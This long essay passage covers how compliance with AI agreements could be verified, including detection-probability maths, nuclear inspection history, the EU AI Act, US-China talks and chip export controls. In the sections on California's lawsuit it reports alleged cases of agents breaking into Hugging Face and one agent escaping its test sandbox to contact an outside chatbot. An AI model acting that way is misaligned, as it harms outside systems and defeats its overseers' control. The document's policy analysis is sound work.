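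### How good do the checks have to be?

Verification can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose B gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if C catches it, compared with obeying the agreement. If p is the probability of detection, B's average gain from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is zero or less when p ≥ G/(G + L). If G is 3 and L is 1, B no longer expects to gain from cheating once the probability of detection reaches 3/4. Two independent layers that each catch half of all violations would be just enough, because together they would miss only a quarter. C would need that level of detection for each of the four claims, since B would violate the one with the weakest detection.

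Tougher penalties can make up for weaker sensors. If L rose from 1 to 3, a 50% chance of detection would be enough. But the formula assumes that B's leaders weigh average gains and losses, and that C can estimate the values they assign to each. If B's leaders thought a secret lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, they might put G at 99 times L, and C would need a 99% chance of catching them. C would also have to catch them early, because B keeps the finished model even if C discovers the training run afterwards.

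False alarms limit how sensitive the checks can be. Suppose C checks 500 workloads, one of which is a real violation, and the check wrongly flags 1% of honest work. C should expect about five false alarms from the 499 honest workloads, so even if the check always catches the real violation, only about one alarm in six is genuine. If B is entirely honest, the chance of no false alarms in 500 checks is under 1%.

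After a few such rounds, C's officials may start to ignore alarms, or B may decide that C is using them as an excuse to snoop. C could raise the standard for an alarm, but it would then miss more real violations. A better option would be to follow up each alarm with a different kind of check. If the second check also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first, the five false alarms would fall to an average of 0.05. In practice, the errors might not be independent, because an unusual but innocent workload could trigger both checks.

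Baker and colleagues suggest that C should escalate its response gradually, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the particular workload, then asking for more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Each step would make C more certain but increase B's potential losses, even if B had done nothing wrong.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security publication War on the Rocks, that seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site, but they could also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

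Each number was, as Daley puts it, a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. No seismologist had calculated either one. If 20 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 15% chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. Both are well below the 75% in the example above, although good intelligence would have helped inspectors choose. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

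The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's account of their argument, each state must see enough to know whether its rival is complying, but that access can also show it where to strike the rival in a war. The conflict is worst when states can't see enough from a distance and the same buildings hold both forbidden and permitted activities. For some weapons, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would reveal too much for the other to accept.

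Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognise, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. States have agreed to limit and inspect missiles, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate, partly because of these difficulties and partly because of political disputes.

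AI data centres fall between the two. Their heavy power use and large cooling systems make them as conspicuous as silos. But the same chips may serve customers and military intelligence on the same day, and nobody can tell the difference from outside. An inspector who checked whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly B could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory trains models.

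Daley proposes a remedy called "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. Arms controllers have done this with simpler objects. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors outside a Soviet factory could X-ray departing missile canisters to check that none held a banned missile that resembled a permitted one. The two governments agreed to limit what the X-rays could show.

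The gateway that sends only hashes and the cluster that releases only a pass or fail follow the same principle. Daley considers such methods unproven against a state, and argues that progress in AI makes the problem harder. A long series of harmless-looking results could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if C combined it with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. B would also have to consider what C's future AI systems might infer from records that C keeps today. Tools that detect violations better therefore also extract secrets better, and B may respond to them by offering less data.

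Deleting records after a fixed period would ease the worry about what could be inferred from them in future, but C would lose evidence it might need later. Limiting what leaves the building is more promising, because B can check a one-word result before it goes out but cannot check whether C has deleted its files.

Daley suggests starting with a more modest agreement than a cap on AI. Each country would declare very large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, so that neither was taken by surprise. Even this would appeal only to countries that expected the race to stay close. A leader that expected to win permanently (the case in which G is 99 times L) would have little reason to give warning.

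### Would such monitoring concentrate too much power?

If a verification system let governments see what every large cluster is doing, and perhaps switch it off, a government could use it to favour loyal companies, find out what its critics are building or cripple a weaker country's economy. Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power.

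Their main protection is to monitor only very large clusters, which would leave out universities, most companies and everyone's personal computers. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, and ways to keep monitoring separate from enforcement. Some proposals would make chips depend on regular digital licences, so whoever issued the licences could shut the chips down. B could issue the licences for its own chips while C only observed each licence being issued, so C would know which chips were active without being able to turn them off.

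Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them, even though the detectors would make interviews much more useful. They also reply that states may impose controls even without verification. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless users as well as armies. If it could verify how buyers used the chips, it could replace some of these restrictions with narrower rules.

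The limit to large clusters is a weaker protection than it seems. Algorithms become more efficient every year, so developers can reach the same capability with fewer chips, and they are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Under a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach forever, inspectors would need to monitor more and more computers.

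Baker and colleagues would have inspectors watch only the most advanced systems, because they think nobody can permanently prevent others from reaching a given level of AI. Governments would meanwhile prepare defences before the same abilities spread. The threshold could then rise with the frontier, perhaps to hundreds of thousands of chips. A rising threshold answers the objection much better than a fixed one, provided that the treaty itself requires the increases.

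Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without large data centres could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States. That should work as long as the two remain rivals. It would fail if they quietly agreed to ignore each other's violations, or to relax a rule that mainly protected everyone else. Giving other countries seats on the inspecting body would help, but only if their experts could see the evidence.

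### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to such an agreement, have started to talk about AI, but not about inspecting each other's data centres. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

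Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo has a stake in this because it provides equipment for this kind of research.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House promised that the two countries' dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

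On 10 November, Bessent outlined plans to exchange views on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, and to report serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. The exchange on testing is closest to protocol-based compliance. If American and Chinese laboratories compared how they test models, they might eventually agree on a common test, which they would need before either side could verify the other's compliance.

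The incident channel could be useful without any monitoring. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents that break into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. It is unclear how the government responsible for the agents would convince its rival that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. A tamper-evident log of what the agents did would give it evidence beyond its own assurance. But the investor Stephen Wu points out that the channel's value depends on what the two sides count as an incident and who answers the call.

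Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

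Such a promise would be very hard to verify. Chip counts, network taps and power meters can reveal a large training run, but not whether an officer in a command centre made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. Spies or defectors might find out, though possibly only after the operation.

Competition also continued during the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to talk. But if Daley is right, the same confidence makes the United States less likely to accept inspections. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

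Researchers can make progress before governments are ready for a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, describes how the two countries might turn their goals for AI into claims they could check. It covers verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. For example, engineers from both countries could build a network tap together and try to defeat it in a test cluster that contained no secrets.

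## What still depends on a state?

American and Chinese engineers could build a network tap that both governments trusted, but it would produce only evidence. A protocol-based scheme also needs a rule, a checker with the authority to act, and a consequence for noncompliance. Each of these depends on a state in some way, and the evidence often does too.

### Turning a legal duty into a check

The EU's AI Act contains some duties that a program can check and others that it can't. The logging duty in Article 12 is largely checkable. A program can confirm that a log exists, that every entry has a valid signature, and that no number is missing from the sequence. Two regulators who ran the program on the same log would get the same answer. But someone must first decide which events suit the system's intended purpose and so belong in the log. For hiring software, that person must decide whether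 to log every applicant's score or only the final decision.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Suppose an employer in C uses the developer's model to screen job applicants, and a manager has to approve each rejection. If the log shows 600 approvals in an hour, or one every six seconds, most people would say that the manager did not oversee the model. At 60 an hour, a court might want to know how long the files were, what the employer had told the manager about the model's errors, and whether managers got into trouble for overruling the model.

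A legislature could replace that judgment with a number, such as a minimum of two minutes per file. A program could check this rule easily, but a manager could satisfy it by leaving each file open while answering emails.

*Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) shows how far engineering can go with Article 14. This Internet-Draft takes the exit gateway that Das also proposed for data leaving a country and applies it to actions by AI systems. Software holds each important action, such as a rejection or a payment, before it takes effect. The manager reviews that exact action, and the approval includes its hash. A gate in front of the personnel database then checks that the action is unchanged, that this manager has the authority to approve it, and that nobody has used the approval before. An approval to reject one applicant therefore can't be used to reject another,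 and an approval to pay €500 can't release €5,000. The gate blocks the action if anything is missing or out of date.

For certain remote biometric identification systems, the Act requires two people to verify each match. The gate could confirm that two different people had approved the match, but not that either of them had looked at the photograph.

Das leaves it to people with legal, regulatory or organisational responsibility to decide, outside the protocol, whether a system is high-risk, whether a practice is prohibited and whether human oversight is sufficient. The gate can apply a rule only after they have decided. Das also considers the legal meaning of the Act an unsuitable subject for an IETF standard. The draft's demonstration software covers only a data privacy example with invented records, not all the controls the draft describes.

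*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes an "Inspector" program that diagnoses breaches of AI law and a "Mechanic" that repairs them, for example by filtering the training data or retraining the model. The Inspector then checks the result. A regulator could run the Inspector while the developer kept control of the Mechanic.

Marino and Lane argue that this kind of automation is inevitable. An AI system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and developers change it so often that a human assessment may be out of date as soon as it is finished. They cite an estimate that compliance with the EU AI Act could be up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system.

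Proponents also acknowledge that real grey areas in the law would threaten the whole approach. Critics of the Act say that its requirements on bias and interpretability are hard to measure because experts have not agreed on benchmarks. To test an Inspector's accuracy, researchers would have to compare its findings with those of human experts who had assessed the same systems by hand. Where the law was unclear, those experts would have to decide what it meant without a judge's authority.

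Defenders of protocols can fairly answer that paper rules are hard to check even when everyone agrees on their meaning. *The Article 10 verification gap*, a post on a European Commission forum, points out that an authority that asks for documents about training data receives a written declaration and has no independent technical means of testing it. A judge would still have to decide whether the manager's oversight was adequate, but a signed record of when the manager opened each file would be better evidence than the employer's assurance.

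### The power to demand answers

Protocols work best for evidence that a developer is willing to produce. States can demand evidence that it would rather keep to itself.

The AI Act lets the European Commission require access to general-purpose models. Draft procedural rules specify that this can include a model's weights and its hosting infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and supports the provision. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that the Commission can also fine providers of these models, up to the same limits as for high-risk systems. If C were the EU, the Commission could therefore ask the developer in A for material not prepared under any protocol, though the pressure to comply would depend on how much the developer valued the European market.

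California's investigation of OpenAI suggests how much a company's voluntary reports can leave out. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company. He sued in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Receipts for customers' answers would not have revealed these internal incidents.

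Legal powers don't guarantee full answers either. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. But a state can go back to court when a company refuses to answer. A foreign regulator that relies on the company's signed reports may never learn that an incident occurred.

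### Who is entitled to judge?

A checker with good evidence and a clear rule can still lack the authority to decide. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained models on personal data without a legal basis, failed to report a data breach and had no system for verifying users' ages. The Court of Rome annulled the entire order after a hearing on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

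ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned the competence of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with its main establishment in one EU country generally answers to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach of 20 March 2023. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as an EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine.

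The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the recognition. The court held instead that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, whatever kind of breach it concerned. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the Irish authority may still take up the allegations. Other European authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

Italy and Ireland apply the same data protection law and could have examined the same evidence. Even with a perfect log of the 2023 breach, the fine would not have survived, because the court decided the case on the location of a subsidiary and did not rule on the breach. If A, B and C agreed on one test and one format for proofs, they would still need a rule about whose regulator decides.

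Protocols could at least make such a mistake easier to correct. The Garante could have sent a complete, signed file to Dublin in an afternoon, and the Irish authority could have repeated every technical check without relying on Italian work. By agreeing to arbitration, members of a private scheme could also choose in advance who judges their disputes, as companies that trade across borders often do. But if the loser refused to pay, the winner would normally have to ask a national court to enforce the decision. Private arbitration works across borders largely because more than 170 states have joined a 1958 convention in which they agree to enforce its results.

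### A failed check has to stop someone

California's complaint alleges that on 20 September 2026, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped from its isolated test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

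Engineers could fix this problem by connecting the alarm to an off switch. Defenders of protocols have a strong point here, because Das's gate blocks any action that lacks a valid approval, which is faster than any court and prevents the harm instead of punishing it. But like the gateway for data, the gate can't stop actions that take another route, and the developer decides whether to install it.

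Someone outside the company must therefore give it a reason to use the gate. A government can deny access to its market, a chip maker can refuse to supply hardware, and a bank or insurer can withhold money. Private companies can apply this pressure without a state's order, as browser makers did to certificate authorities, but they may stop if it drives away a valuable customer.

Bonta wants a court to put pressure on OpenAI. The state claims that the company misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. It also calls the company's testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. IBTimes UK's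 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that the state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count the violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Even so, the changes to OpenAI's testing and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

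In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The objection has some force, because a lawsuit binds only its defendants and a common standard would apply to every lab, but published reports don't compensate anyone.

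Victims need courts because they usually haven't agreed to anything, as Goldsmith argued about people defamed online. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Proof that ChatGPT was running a tested model would not resolve that claim. A court may have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn someone, whether a warning could have prevented the shooting, and how much the company should pay.

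A protocol could make some payments automatic. Developers might deposit money when they joined a scheme, and software could release it to customers whenever a proof failed. This would suit breaches that a program can detect and for which compensation can be set in advance, such as serving an untested model. It would work much less well for injuries, because people would have to decide who was hurt, what caused the harm and what the loss was worth. The compensation for a serious injury could also exceed the deposit, and the victim would then need a court that could reach the developer's other assets, most of which might be in A.

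### Checks that enforce borders

Verification tools can also strengthen territorial control. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but its officials may struggle to locate the chips after a sale. A location check adds timing to attestation. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

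No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the chip's key.

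The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give exporters 180 days to equip the chips it covers for these checks, and would require them to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip, or if it turned up somewhere its licence did not allow. A House committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

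Supporters then tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. The House sponsor's amendment (Huizenga, 2026) begins with a study of which mechanisms could reliably show that a chip had been diverted or accessed illegally. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in the bill, so mandatory location checks remained a proposal.

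The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could weaken the security of systems that use the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, answers that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, and that adding a location check would require little technical change. It also argues that the checks would let officials approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. Buyers in C could be better off with a chip that reports its location than with no chip.

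China has already objected to the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had them. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models* (2026) links the dispute to US lawmakers' suggestions that chips should allow tracking and remote disabling, and to China's wider scepticism about Western verification technology. The Act could cause this problem even without including a shutdown function, because Chinese buyers would still have to trust an American manufacturer about what else the chip can do.

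Location checks don't catch a Chinese company that uses chips in another country over the internet. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The United States can therefore use the chips in a data centre in B to influence what the centre offers its customers. To show that it complied, the data centre would need reliable records of who used its machines. Signed logs that help C's regulator check a safety test could also serve this purpose.

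### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US government had already restricted access to finished models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it would need a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within a country. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg article, reports that the requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

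The order covered people as well as places. Under American export rules, giving certain technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so Anthropic also had to cut off its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

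Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether these powers cover access to a chatbot. A user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers.

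On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

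If the developer in A had been Anthropic, C's regulator could have had perfect proof that Fable 5 had passed the agreed test, and people in C would still have lost access, because A's government could give orders to a company on its own territory. Better verification might even have made things worse for them. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality at once, it could have cut off only foreigners and kept serving Americans. The US government would have had less reason to lift the order quickly.

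A published test could have made the dispute easier to resolve, which is a good argument for protocols. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It adds that other public models could find the same software flaws without anyone bypassing safeguards. With an agreed test, the government could have compared Fable with those models and published the result, at least in outline. Instead, neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

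### Who may object, and who can leave?

The June order was hard to defend as a public decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair process set out in statute.

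Americans at least had ways to object to the order. Kessler had to answer questions from elected representatives. Six days after the order, a congressional letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), raised the order's implications for the wider AI industry. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the order. Most users in C had no vote or representative in the United States.

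A technical standard could put many more people in that position. Anyone may comment on an Internet-Draft, but few people have the time or knowledge. Suppose a lender's AI system passes every check in a private scheme and still refuses someone a loan because of where she lives. She can't vote out the people who wrote the standard, and they don't owe her an explanation. If C's law requires the standard, she may at least be able to challenge that law in court or ask her representative to change it.

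Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, members of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, argue that credible AI oversight needs independent overseers, external standards and transparency (summarised in Hendrix, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*). Protocols can help a good deal with transparency, and a standard can come from outside the company. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the key holder is independent. Someone still has to appoint the overseers and protect them from the companies they check.

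Private standards have an advantage over national law because members are free to leave. A developer that thinks a test is badly designed can join another scheme, and competition may improve the tests. A company can escape a national law only by giving up the market or moving its activity. But developers with dangerous models also have the strongest reason to leave a scheme. If every major cloud company required the same certificate, a developer that left might lose its business. The freedom to leave also doesn't help people harmed by a model, since they never joined the scheme.

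C's legislature could give a standard more legitimacy by adopting it in law. If the law named version 3 of a test, legislators would have approved the test being enforced, but they would have to amend the law whenever that version became outdated. Naming "the latest version" would let engineers keep the test up to date, but it would also let them change people's legal duties without a vote in C. As a compromise, the legislature could let engineers update the questions but keep control of the pass mark. Someone would still have to check that the new questions were no easier than the old ones.

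### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are as hard to regulate through protocols as through territorial law, because people who run their own copies need not take part. A model with 400 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up about 200 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can run on a small group of data-centre GPUs. The original developer may have published a signed report showing that the model passed the agreed test, but that report no longer applies to a copy that a user has retrained to remove its safeguards.

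Many legal rules also treat open models more lightly. Marino and Lane note that the EU's Act potentially exempts open-source systems from some duties, and according to Harvard Law Review, American export rules make an exception for widely disseminated software. Tight control over closed models may therefore encourage people to use open ones. NDTV Profit reports that critics of the June order argued it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up with American companies.

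Protocols are still useful to people who want to use open models responsibly. A hospital in C can compare hashes to make sure its copy is the tested version. Other laboratories can repeat the test without asking the developer for access, which makes open models easier to evaluate than closed ones. Cloud companies can also refuse to host files that lack a valid report. That would limit large public services, but not a small group with its own GPUs.

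States have only somewhat better options. A government can prosecute people who use a model to cause harm and order local websites to remove the model, much as Goldsmith suggested for foreign web pages, but no court can recall every copy. The best time to act is before publication, while the developer still controls the weights. A could require the developer to pass the agreed test before releasing the weights. If A did not, C could ban the model at home but would still have to prepare for someone abroad to use it.
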